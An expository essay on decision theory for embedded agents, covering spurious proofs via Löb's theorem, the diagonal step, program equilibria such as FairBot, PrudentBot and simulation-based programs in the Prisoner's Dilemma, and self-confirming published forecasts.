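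*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that spends a limited time searching for a proof that taking 5 yields x and taking 10 yields y, with x greater than y. It takes 5 if it finds one and 10 otherwise. *Embedded Agency* argues from Löb's theorem that the agent always takes 5 if it searches for long enough. This argument has a gap, because the usual form of the theorem does not account for time limits. S may not be able to prove "if a proof exists, the agent finds it", since the only proofs might be too long. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length closes the gap when the limit is large enough.

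An agent can try to avoid spurious proofs by searching for the shortest proofs first and comparing the actions by the first proofs it finds. This works in the simple five-and-ten problem because the proofs of the correct amounts are very short. However, *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows that a spurious proof can be shorter than the natural one.

In his example, the agent gets 5 for taking action 1 and 10 for taking any other action. A separate program, Q, gives the agent a proof. If the agent verifies that the proof is valid and shows some action to be best, it takes that action. Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it takes any other action, it gets at most 5", where both conditionals are material. Q searches through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, then gives that proof to the agent.

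If X is provable, then Q finds a proof, the agent takes action 1, and X is true. This reasoning can be formalised in S, so by Löb's theorem S proves X. The agent receives a valid proof and loses 5 dollars. Checking that proofs are valid is therefore not enough to protect an agent from a badly chosen source of proofs.

Slepnev then adds a long calculation that the universe performs before it pays the 10 dollars. The natural proof that another action is better gets longer because it has to cover this calculation. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it relies on the agent never reaching that part of the program. An agent that tries actions with short proofs first may therefore find the spurious proof by accident.

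### The diagonal step with an oracle

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy in 2011, which he first put as the rule "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The agent begins with an extra step:

```
agent:
  for each action a:
    if S proves "agent ≠ a", return a
  continue as before
```

This diagonal step is also called the chicken rule, because Slepnev (2011) describes the agent as playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev published the version with an oracle in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

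If S proved "agent ≠ a" for some action a, the agent would return the first such action, and S would have proved something false. Since S is sound, it proves no such sentence, and the agent never acts on the diagonal step. But including the step changes what S can prove. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof of "agent = 10 → universe = 0" would lead to a proof of "agent ≠ 10", which the step rules out. The agent therefore records 10 as the value of action 10 and 5 as the value of action 5, and takes the 10 dollars.

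Slepnev first wrote that acting on the diagonal step would make S inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. The difference matters because an oracle's answers can depend on facts that S can neither prove nor disprove, so a theory might be consistent and still prove a false sentence about an agent that uses an oracle.

We have just proved that the agent takes 10, although S cannot prove it. These facts are consistent because our argument assumes that S is sound, which S cannot prove. The diagonal step prevents the agent from being predicted within S, its own proof system, but anyone who reasons with S plus this assumption can predict it.

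*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) compares the step with the contrary program in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. A predictor that never gives a false answer can't give any answer about such a program, and S similarly cannot prove which action the agent takes. S can still prove conditionals such as "agent = 10 → universe = 10", which are all the agent needs for its comparison.

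### The diagonal step with a time limit

Vladimir_Nesov also describes a version for agents that have no oracle, using Newcomb's problem. A predictor fills two boxes. The first contains 1,000 dollars. The second contains 1,000,000 dollars if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. In Python, the problem looks like this:

```python
def world():
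    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The agent returns 1 to take only the second box and 2 to take both. The predictor is always right because it runs the agent's own program. Let A be the agent's output and U the amount it gets. The text of `world` is enough to prove

A = 1 → U = 1,000,000

A = 2 → U = 1,000,

however the agent makes its choice. But if the agent takes both boxes, "A = 1 → U = 0" is true as well. An agent that found this conditional before the first of the two above would take both boxes, and its choice would make the conditional true.

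Suppose the two natural proofs have length at most L and the agent goes through proofs in order of length. Let N be the number of steps it needs to cover every proof of length up to L. The agent will have a value for each action by step N, so it only has to avoid predicting its own decision until then. In the finite diagonal step, the agent searches through proofs for a fixed number of steps before comparing its options. If it finds a proof of "A ≠ 1" or "A ≠ 2", it immediately takes the action that the proof rules out.

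A search of N steps is too short to exclude spurious values. It rules out any proof of "A ≠ 1" of length up to L, but "A = 1 → U = 0" might have a proof of that length even if "A ≠ 1" has only longer ones. We can say how much longer, because the following three parts together prove "A ≠ 1":

- a proof of "A = 1 → U = 1,000,000", of length at most L;
- the spurious proof of "A = 1 → U = 0", of length at most L;
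- a few lines showing that U cannot have both values.

The combined proof is slightly longer than 2L. Let M be the number of steps needed to cover all proofs of that length. If the diagonal step runs for M steps, any spurious value the agent could find within N steps would lead to a proof of "A ≠ 1" or "A ≠ 2" within M steps. The agent would then take the action that S had proved it would not take, which is impossible if S is sound. So the agent finds only the correct values, takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

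L is a length, while N and M count steps, so M has to be far more than twice N. If proofs are written in an alphabet of 20 symbols, L is 1,000 and the few extra lines take 50 symbols, there are 20¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of length 1,000 and 20²⁰⁵⁰ of length 2,050. If the agent checks one text per step, M is greater than the square of N. No physical computer could complete even the shorter search, but unlike the version with an oracle, this agent is an ordinary program that eventually halts.

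S does prove which action this agent takes, since a proof can trace the agent's run to the end. The diagonal step only guarantees that every such proof is too long to find within M steps.

A commenter called endoself objected that L may depend on N. The number of steps is part of the agent's program, so a larger number could make proofs about the agent longer. That would increase L, which would require a still longer search, and so on. Vladimir_Nesov agreed that this could happen. It doesn't happen in the Newcomb example, because the natural proofs use only the text of `world`. He replied that, in general, one needs a value of L that remains an upper bound even after M has been calculated from it and written into the agent.

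Such a value does not always exist. In the example above, M is about 20²⁰⁵⁰, a number with 2,668 digits. If the natural proofs had to include this number written out in full, they would be longer than 1,000 symbols. Doubling L would roughly double the number of digits in M, so increasing L would never make it large enough. If the program instead contains a short expression such as "20 to the power 2,050", and the proofs never need to expand it, a suitable L may exist.

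### Does the proof contain a self-prediction?

The spurious proof can look like a self-fulfilling prediction, in which the agent takes 5 because it predicts that it will. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* generalises this reading of Löb's theorem. It compares an agent that believes "if I believe X, then X is true" with a person whose confidence in her ability to improve helps her to improve. The post suggests that there are many such self-fulfilling beliefs, and that an agent should choose the most useful ones.

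Löb's theorem allows no such choice. If S proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. If it also proved □¬φ → ¬φ, it would prove ¬φ and be inconsistent. In the five-and-ten problem, the lists of amounts determine whether S proves "agent = 5" or "agent = 10", so the agent cannot pick the better of the two. The agents meant in the post settle their beliefs gradually and may have some freedom before they finish, but that freedom would not come from Löb's theorem.

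Whether a sentence can predict its own provability is an older question. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence with code number q that expresses that the sentence with code number q is provable. Is it provable, or can the theory neither prove nor refute it? Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses for "provable". He accepted any formula that S proves of a code number exactly when the sentence with that code is provable. Two such formulas, which Henkin suggested as simpler versions of Kreisel's own, are:

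| Formula for "x is provable" | Meaning of the number | Resulting sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = t or □x | t is the code of "t = t or □t" | t = t or □t | provable |
| x ≠ u and □x | u is the code of "u ≠ u and □u" | u ≠ u and □u | refutable |

The first formula adds a sentence that is already provable, and the second removes one that is unprovable, so both are true of the same sentences as □. In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that "provable or equal to t" is a different proposition from "provable", even if the two are true of the same sentences, and he wanted an answer for the standard formula.

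Löb's theorem gives that answer. If S proves η ↔ □η, then it proves □η → η, and so by the theorem it proves η. Every sentence that fits Henkin's description is therefore provable, provided that a standard formula expresses provability. Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's problem, and a referee suggested the more general theorem. According to Halbach and Visser, Henkin later confirmed that he was the referee.

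Halbach and Visser note that Henkin's question did not mention self-reference at all. People now usually phrase it as a question about "the sentence that says of itself that it is provable", and they find that this phrase may fail to pick out a single sentence. Halbach (2021) illustrates the difficulty in his lecture slides *Self-Reference in Arithmetic* with two sentences:

(A) (A) = (A).

(B) (B) = (A).

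Sentence (A) is true and (B) is false, yet each can be read as ascribing to itself the property of being identical with (A). Similarly, for the second formula in the table, substituting u gives a refutable sentence, while the standard proof of the diagonal lemma gives a provable one. Each sentence applies the formula to a term that names its own code, so the result can depend on how the sentence is constructed as well as on the formula. Halbach also reports a formula, due to Visser, for which the standard construction gives a refutable sentence, and another, due to Lavinia Picollo, for which it gives one that is neither provable nor refutable in S.

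If the formula satisfies the derivability conditions, these differences disappear, because all of its fixed points are provably equivalent to "0 = 0". In the five-and-ten problem, "agent = 5" is such a fixed point, since S proves both "agent = 5" and □(agent = 5). But "0 = 0" is also a fixed point, so a sentence can be a fixed point of □ without predicting anything about itself. The spurious proof uses only the equivalence between λ and □λ → φ, the derivability conditions and the text of the agent, so it does not depend on any sentence predicting something about itself.

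Kreisel's examples do matter for agents in another way, because two tests for provability may accept exactly the same sentences although only one satisfies the derivability conditions. An agent that used the other test would get the same answers, but the derivation of "agent = 5" might fail because S could not prove the necessary facts about the test. As with the programs `p` and `q`, it isn't enough to know which function the test computes.

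### What the diagonal step leaves unsolved

In Benson-Tilsen's model, the diagonal step is close to unavoidable. Suppose every list of amounts begins with an impossible amount, larger than anything the universe can pay. S proves "agent = a → universe = impossible amount" only if it proves "agent ≠ a". If it did, the agent would record the impossible amount for a and take an action with that value, so S would have proved something false. These lists therefore have the same effect as the diagonal step, without a separate rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that if an agent knows only its actions and the possible amounts, no other search order guarantees the best result, except that the agent may begin each list with the highest possible amount if there is one.

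He does not consider this solution satisfactory. The agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would keep the diagonal step if it could rewrite its program. The method is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any action with probability 0. In one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this rule might raise the probability only from 0 to an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number.

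Uncertainty about one's own behaviour does not remove the problem either. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that is almost certain to take the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would probably do other harmful things. The agent can now assign a value to going right without assuming anything impossible, but the value is low because the agent would be broken if it went right. An agent that goes left for this reason makes much the same mistake as the agent that takes 5 dollars.

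The diagonal step also does not exclude every misleading conditional. Benson-Tilsen assumes that S can prove the correct amount for each action, which need not be true. The post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe where it is false when S is Peano arithmetic, or PA:

```
universe:
  if agent = 1:
    if PA is consistent, return 10
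    otherwise, return 0
  otherwise, return 5

agent:
  if PA proves "agent = 1 → universe = 10", return 1
  otherwise, return 2
```

PA is consistent, so an agent that took action 1 would get 10. But PA proves "agent = 1 → universe = 0", because the following argument can be formalised in PA. Suppose the agent returns 1. Then PA proves "agent = 1 → universe = 10". PA also proves that this proof exists, and therefore that the agent returns 1. So PA proves that the universe returns 10. Since the universe returns 10 only if PA is consistent, PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent theory does that, so PA is inconsistent and the universe returns 0.

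PA does not prove "agent ≠ 1", because that would amount to proving that some sentence has no proof in PA, and hence that PA is consistent. So a diagonal step would not be triggered. The argument still works, with a few more cases, if we add a diagonal step to the beginning of the agent's program. The agent then takes action 2 and gets 5.

One reader of Slepnev's 2011 post had suggested calling a conditional P → Q silly if "not P" or Q has a shorter proof than any proof of P → Q. The misleading conditional in this universe is not silly by this definition, because PA proves neither "agent ≠ 1" nor "universe = 0". Slepnev replied that he could defeat the suggestion by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

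Slepnev claimed only that his agent takes the action its formal system proves best, if there is one. The agent with the added diagonal step meets this standard, since PA proves that action 1 yields 0 and action 2 yields 5. Seeing that action 1 would have been better requires knowing that PA is consistent and reading "if the agent takes action 1" as a counterfactual.

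## Programs that read each other's source code

An agent that searches for proofs about its universe may share that universe with another agent that searches for proofs about it. The standard setting for this is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such games, gives a simple version in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. A player who defects takes 1 dollar, and a player who cooperates gives the other player 3 dollars. The table lists the first player's payoff first:

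| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players meet once and care only about their own money. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns a player 1 dollar more than cooperating. So both defect and get 1 dollar each, although they would have got 3 dollars each if both had cooperated.

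*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes the game theorist J. V. Howard's version of an old argument for cooperating. The other player is rational, very similar to me and in the same situation, so it will do whatever I do, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum. We will therefore either both cooperate or both defect, so I should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

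Suppose that each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program as input and returns C or D. Following Moshe Tennenholtz, game theorists call a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could get more by changing only their own program. Similarity is hard to judge between people but can be defined exactly for programs. "It is just like me" can mean that the other program has the same text as mine, that it computes the same function, or that one can prove in a formal theory that it will act as mine does.

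### Comparing texts

Several authors, starting with Preston McAfee in 1984, independently found this program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
  let r be my own text
  if opponent = r, return C
  otherwise, return D
```

The line "let r be my own text" uses a quine. If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs return C and each player gets 3 dollars. If one player submits any other text, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 dollar, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

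The informal argument is sound for two deterministic programs with identical source code. Each receives the other's source code, so both receive the same input and therefore give the same output.

Suppose one player adds a comment such as "# good luck" to the program. The two programs' texts now differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 dollar. An extra space would have the same effect. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a player who writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate".

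Adding the comment changes the function the program computes as well as its text, because the original returns C only on the original text and the commented version returns C only on the commented text. A programmer can write a different program that computes the same function as CliqueBot by storing CliqueBot's text in it and having it return C only on that text. When the two play, the new program reads CliqueBot's text and cooperates, while CliqueBot reads a text other than its own and defects, so the new program gets 0 and CliqueBot gets 4. The informal argument therefore fails if "just like me" means only "computes the same function", because the two programs receive different inputs.

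A program can use a looser test than checking whether its opponent's source code is identical to its own. In a tournament that Filan took part in, many programs cooperated with any opponent whose text contained a string that on its own would mean "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalls that in an earlier tournament the winning program contained the right words but defected anyway.

### Running the opponent

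A program can ignore how its opponent is written and look only at what it does:

```
copycat(opponent):
  let r be my own text
  run opponent on r, and return its output
```

`copycat` checks one value of its opponent's function and matches its own action to it, so adding a comment to the opponent makes no difference unless it changes the opponent's output. `copycat` does not check whether the two programs compute the same function, which no program can do in general. But when `copycat` plays against itself, each run starts another and neither program ever halts, for the same reason that the earlier program `same` never halts.

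Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs this with one extra line, where ε is a small positive probability:

```
grounded(opponent):
  let r be my own text
  with probability ε, return C
  otherwise, run opponent on r, and return its output
```

Suppose both players submit `grounded`. The first run always happens, the second happens with probability 1 − ε, the third with probability (1 − ε)², and so on. The expected number of runs is

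1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

If ε is 0.05, the average is 20 runs. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* objects that this program can take a long time, but with this ε the chance of needing more than 100 runs is only about 0.6 per cent.

The innermost run returns C and every other run copies it, so both programs cooperate with probability 1, not just with probability ε. The extra line also determines which of two outcomes occurs, which `copycat` leaves open. If p is the probability that the program cooperates with itself, `copycat` requires only p = p, which any value satisfies. For `grounded` the equation is p = ε + (1 − ε)p, whose only solution is 1. If the extra line returned D instead, the equation would be p = (1 − ε)p, whose only solution is 0.

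To see when this is an equilibrium, let one player submit a program that cooperates with `grounded` with probability p. Then `grounded` cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. The player gets 1 dollar for defecting and 3 dollars if `grounded` cooperates, which comes on average to

(1 − p) + 3(ε + (1 − ε)p) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is at most 2/3, no value of p does better than p = 1, which gives 3 dollars. When ε is 0.05, a program that always defects gets only 1.15 dollars. Oesterheld compares `grounded` to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

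### Proving that the opponent cooperates

Vladimir Slepnev proposed a program that searches for a proof instead of running its opponent. Barasz and colleagues call it FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
  let r be my own text
  if PA proves "opponent returns C on r", return C
  otherwise, return D
```

PA again stands for Peano arithmetic, and for now FairBot has a provability oracle. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

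When two FairBots meet, it may seem that they could equally well both cooperate or both defect, but Löb's theorem settles the matter. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". Their texts may differ. PA proves:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. (from the texts of the programs)
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). (a proof of both sentences contains a proof of each)
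3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). (from 1 and 2)
4. A ∧ B. (from 3 by Löb's theorem)

Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. The derivation uses only the condition under which each program returns C, so it still works if one program contains an extra comment or is written in a different programming language. The two programs can even use different formal theories, if those theories share a part strong enough for the derivation.

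The outcome here is cooperation rather than defection only because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate. Two programs that each defect if PA proves that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, will defect against each other. The proof uses the same four steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

FairBot searches for a proof of what its opponent does, not a proof that its opponent does the same as FairBot. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell designed a program closer to the informal argument. It cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes it under the name CIMCIC. By Löb's theorem, two of these programs also cooperate with each other, since a proof of A ∧ B would yield proofs of both A → B and B → A.

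If PA is sound, it never proves that CIMCIC defects. The conditional is a material one, so if PA proved that CIMCIC defects, it would also prove the conditional, and CIMCIC would cooperate. This protects CIMCIC from spurious proofs as a diagonal step would, without a separate rule.

### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that returns C whatever it reads, and so gets 3 dollars when it could have had 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue against regarding this as a virtue, since many things behave like CooperateBot but are not things one would want to repay. In their example, a person with a cold could infect her friends by going out, and the virus could mutate and put her in hospital. With suitable payoffs, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always "cooperates" by staying mild, but she has no reason to cooperate in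 return by spreading it.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, also checks how its opponent treats DefectBot, which always returns D:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
  let r be my own text
  if PA proves "opponent returns C on r"
    and PA+1 proves "opponent returns D on DefectBot",
    return C
  otherwise, return D
```

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects and gets 4 dollars.

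FairBot passes the second test, but only because the test uses PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent theory would prove everything, so proving that PA lacks this proof would also prove that PA is consistent, which PA+1 can do but PA cannot. Since FairBot passes the second test, PrudentBot cooperates with it exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and the derivation for two FairBots applies again. PrudentBot also cooperates with its own copies, and like FairBot it is unexploitable.

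Barasz and colleagues prove that a simpler program could not do as well if it decided only by what PA proves about its opponent's action towards it. Suppose PA proves that such a program, X, cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot's search succeeds and that FairBot cooperates with X. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X as well, so X must treat the two opponents alike and cooperate with CooperateBot too.

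### Unique fixed points

FairBot and PrudentBot are both what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent decides what to do based on what it can prove about how its opponent acts towards it or towards simpler modal agents such as DefectBot. One can describe its behaviour with a formula in provability logic, the branch of logic that studies the operator □.

For two FairBots the formulas are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, which together give A ↔ □□A. By a theorem of provability logic, if every p in F(p) is inside a □, then p ↔ F(p) has a solution and all its solutions are provably equivalent. Since "0 = 0" is a solution of A ↔ □□A, A is provable and the FairBots cooperate. The theorem does not apply to two copies of `copycat`, because their formula, A ↔ B, has no □. That formula allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

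Even a contrary agent has a fixed point in this setting. Suppose a program cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects, and it plays against a copy of itself. If A is the statement that the program cooperates and □ means "PA proves", then A ↔ □¬A, and the solution is the sentence "PA is inconsistent". This sentence is false, so both copies defect, but PA cannot prove that they do.

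Because the solutions are unique, two modal agents' formulas alone determine how they act towards each other. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that calculates the outcome. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently even when they compute the same function.

No program, including PrudentBot, does best against all opponents, because for every program X there is an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Restricting the opponents to modal agents does not help much. A modal agent that Barasz and colleagues call TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot.

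### Proofs of limited length

Without an oracle, FairBot can search through all proofs of at most N characters and defect if it finds none. As in the five-and-ten problem with a time limit, the usual form of Löb's theorem does not cover this program, because the proof that the theorem guarantees may be longer than N characters.

In 2016 Critch proved a version of the theorem that closes this gap. Roughly, let φ(N) be a sentence that may mention N. If PA proves, for all large N, that φ(N) is true if it has a proof of at most N characters, then PA proves φ(N) for all large enough N. When φ(N) states that two FairBots with limit N cooperate, the assumption holds because each of them would find the proof. Oesterheld reports that two bounded FairBots cooperate when N is large enough.

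A large enough N exists because the length of the proof grows much more slowly than N. Raising the limit from a million to a trillion adds only six digits wherever the limit appears in the program's text, but it allows proofs a million times as long. The diagonal step with a time limit did not always have this advantage, because writing out its limit could take more characters than the proofs were allowed to contain.

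If every proof that a program will cooperate with a bounded FairBot is longer than N characters, FairBot defects even though the program would cooperate. The search is also impractically slow, because the number of texts to check grows exponentially with N. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for bounded programs with the right limits, but Oesterheld notes that the details matter more for PrudentBot and leave open problems.

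### Different opponents and more players

Oesterheld's note shows that players who write their programs separately can cooperate even if they choose different methods. When `grounded` plays FairBot, it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move, so PA proves that if FairBot cooperates, `grounded` does too. PA also proves that FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that `grounded` does. PA therefore proves that `grounded` cooperates if there is a proof that it does. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

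FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and `grounded` all cooperate with one another, and any two of them form an equilibrium. For this to work, PrudentBot has to be modified to accept a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with, say, 95 per cent probability, because `grounded` cooperates even with DefectBot with probability ε. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four. Oesterheld calls the four programs robust, but says in the interview that nobody has turned robustness into a formal solution concept like Nash equilibrium.

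Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prefer simulation to proof because one can run an opponent such as a large neural network even if one cannot prove anything useful about it. With three players, however, `grounded` has two opponents to simulate, so each run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, which is more than one when ε is below 1/2. A run halts if it stops at once or if both of the runs it starts halt, so the probability q of halting satisfies q = ε + (1 − ε)q². When ε is below 1/2, q is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 0.1, the programs halt with probability only 1/9.

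Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.04, the count is 3. The program then simulates all the players on the same sequence with one, two or three numbers removed from the front, so the counts in those runs are 2, 1 and 0. A run with count 0 acts without simulating anybody, so the simulation ends. The programs can also respond to the whole series of simulated moves, as players of a repeated game do. With this method, an equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could jointly reach, provided each player gets more than the others could limit her to.

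Full cooperation can depend on the shared random numbers. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate, and a lone defector gets 14. The other two can enforce a split of 9 each only if both hire a lawyer. With shared random numbers, both can detect a defection in the same simulated round. Without them, pirate 1 can defect with probability 3/4 in a way that each of the others detects independently, with probability at most 3/4. Both then hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average, more than the 10 he gets when all cooperate. Punishing him by defecting works no better. Cooper and colleagues prove that, given a mild condition on halting, no program that only simulates its opponents can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared random numbers.

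### Recognising oneself under another description

Looking for one's own text can also mislead an agent that has no opponent to outwit. Vladimir Nesov shows this in *Controlling Constant Programs* with a variant of the earlier program for Newcomb's problem:

```python
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

As before, 1 means taking only the second box and 2 means taking both. The predictor now runs `agent2`, a program that always gives the same output as `agent` but has quite different source code.

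Suppose the agent searches `world2` for its own text and works out how the result depends on the places where that text appears. It finds the text only in the last line, so it treats the contents of the second box as fixed. Whatever they are, returning 2 adds 1,000 dollars, so the agent returns 2. But then `agent2` also returns 2, the second box is empty, and the agent gets 1,000 dollars.

An agent that reasons by proof can do better if its theory proves that `agent` and `agent2` have the same output. The agent can then derive that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 dollars and returning 2 yields 1,000. Nesov concludes that the agent should work out from the two programs where its decision enters the world, rather than being told, because any list supplied in advance may leave out a place where the same decision appears in another form.

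Some decision theorists would defend taking both boxes because the agent's act does not cause the prediction. They would accept the two conditionals but deny that these are the right guide to action. Even so, the example establishes that an agent cannot find such conditionals by matching text.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

In the cases so far, being able to prove more about the other program has helped. Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which this ability hurts the agent, and Slepnev published a formal model of it in 2011. The problem is called "agent simulates predictor" because the predictor is weak and the agent is powerful enough to simulate it.

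Suppose the predictor searches for a short proof that the agent will take only the second box. If it finds one, it puts the million in that box. Otherwise, it leaves the box empty. The agent searches through much longer proofs, including one that traces the predictor's whole run and shows what is in the box.

If the box were full, the agent would prove that taking one box yields 1,000,000 dollars and taking both yields 1,001,000, so it would take both. But the predictor fills the box only after proving that the agent takes one, and a sound theory cannot prove that if it is false. So the box is empty. The agent proves that taking one box yields 0 dollars and taking both yields 1,000, so it takes both and gets 1,000 dollars. A program consisting of the single line "return 1" gets 1,000,000 dollars, because the predictor can easily prove that it takes one box.

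A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out that, because the agent's theory does not prove the predictor's theory consistent, one could argue that taking both boxes is right. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing yields nothing and fails to prove that it yields a million.

Vladimir_Nesov proposed extending the diagonal step from the agent's own action to the predictor's. The agent searches proofs for M steps, and if it proves that the predictor expects it to take one box, it takes both. If the theory is sound, this rule is never triggered, because the predictor expects one-boxing only when it has proved it. The agent therefore cannot prove within M steps that the box is full. It may still be able to prove the conditional "if I take one box, the box is full" and act on it. Nesov hoped that this would make the agent simple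 enough for the weak predictor to prove that it takes one box, but he listed proving this as an open problem.

Wei Dai, who first described updateless decision theory, objected that the rule seems to defeat its own purpose. If the predictor expects one-boxing, a trace of its run proves this, and an agent that checks every proof up to a sufficient length must find the trace. The diagonal step could then keep the agent from finding it only by making the predictor not expect one-boxing. Nesov replied that M is very small compared with what the agent could do, so the agent would find the conditional early and decide before it had searched far enough to simulate the predictor. This answers the objection only if the conditional has a short proof, which nobody had shown, and it means the agent gets the million by not using its greater power.

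Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents whose decisions it should make unpredictable, and he thought this problem might be fatal to the approach. Nesov answered that he was collecting uses of a trick, not proposing a complete decision procedure. He suggested that an agent might keep all sorts of facts unprovable on their own but provable given an assumption about what the agent does.

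## A forecast that changes what it forecasts

A predictor may affect what it predicts by publishing its forecast, even if nobody can read its program. When a newspaper says that petrol stations will probably run dry at the weekend, drivers fill their tanks early, which makes a shortage more likely. Drivers who hear a radio station forecast a traffic jam may take other roads and prevent it.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. A forecaster might try to correct for a forecast's effect, but the corrected forecast has an effect too, which calls for another correction, and so on.

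The premise of this argument is that every forecast changes the outcome, and its conclusion is that no forecast matches the outcome. A forecast is self-defeating if people make it false by reacting to it, and self-confirming if it comes true when someone announces it. A self-confirming forecast can change the outcome a great deal and still match the result, so the conclusion does not follow from the premise.

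### The replies of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) answered the argument as it applies to forecasts of a market price, and Herbert Simon answered it the same year for election polls. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, as Palacio-Vera explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), suppliers base their plans on a published price P, and the market then settles at a price R(P). The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Simon considered polls that draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or towards the one behind (an underdog effect).

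Both papers rely on a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. In its simplest case, f is a function that takes every number from 0 to 1 to a number from 0 to 1. If f is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps, then f has a fixed point.

The earlier argument that 1 − x has a fixed point works for every such f. Let h(p) = f(p) − p. Since f(p) lies between 0 and 1, h(0) is at least 0 and h(1) is at most 0. The function h is continuous, so h(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1, which means f(p) = p.

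If f is the public's reaction function, the fixed point is a self-confirming forecast. A forecast for three or more outcomes consists of several numbers, so proving that a fixed point exists requires the general form of Brouwer's theorem, which is harder to prove. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is making a correct private prediction, not publishing one.

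### One self-confirming forecast, none or several

Suppose that the probability of a petrol shortage is 0.3 if the newspaper announces that there will be none, and that it rises steadily to 0.8 if the newspaper announces that a shortage is certain. The reaction function is

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p,

and the only solution of p = 0.3 + 0.5p is 0.6. The endless corrections are no obstacle here. A forecaster who starts at 0 corrects this to 0.3, then to 0.45, then to 0.525, and each correction halves the remaining distance to 0.6.

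Now consider an election with a strong underdog effect. A candidate gets 40 per cent of the vote if the forecast gives her at least half, and 60 per cent if it gives her less:

f(p) = 0.4 if p is at least 0.5, and 0.6 otherwise.

No forecast of her share is correct. Announcing 0.4 leads to a share of 0.6, and announcing 0.6 leads to a share of 0.4. Brouwer's theorem does not apply because f jumps at 0.5.

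A bank run can have several self-confirming forecasts, since people withdraw their money when they expect others to do so. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use this S-shaped example:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

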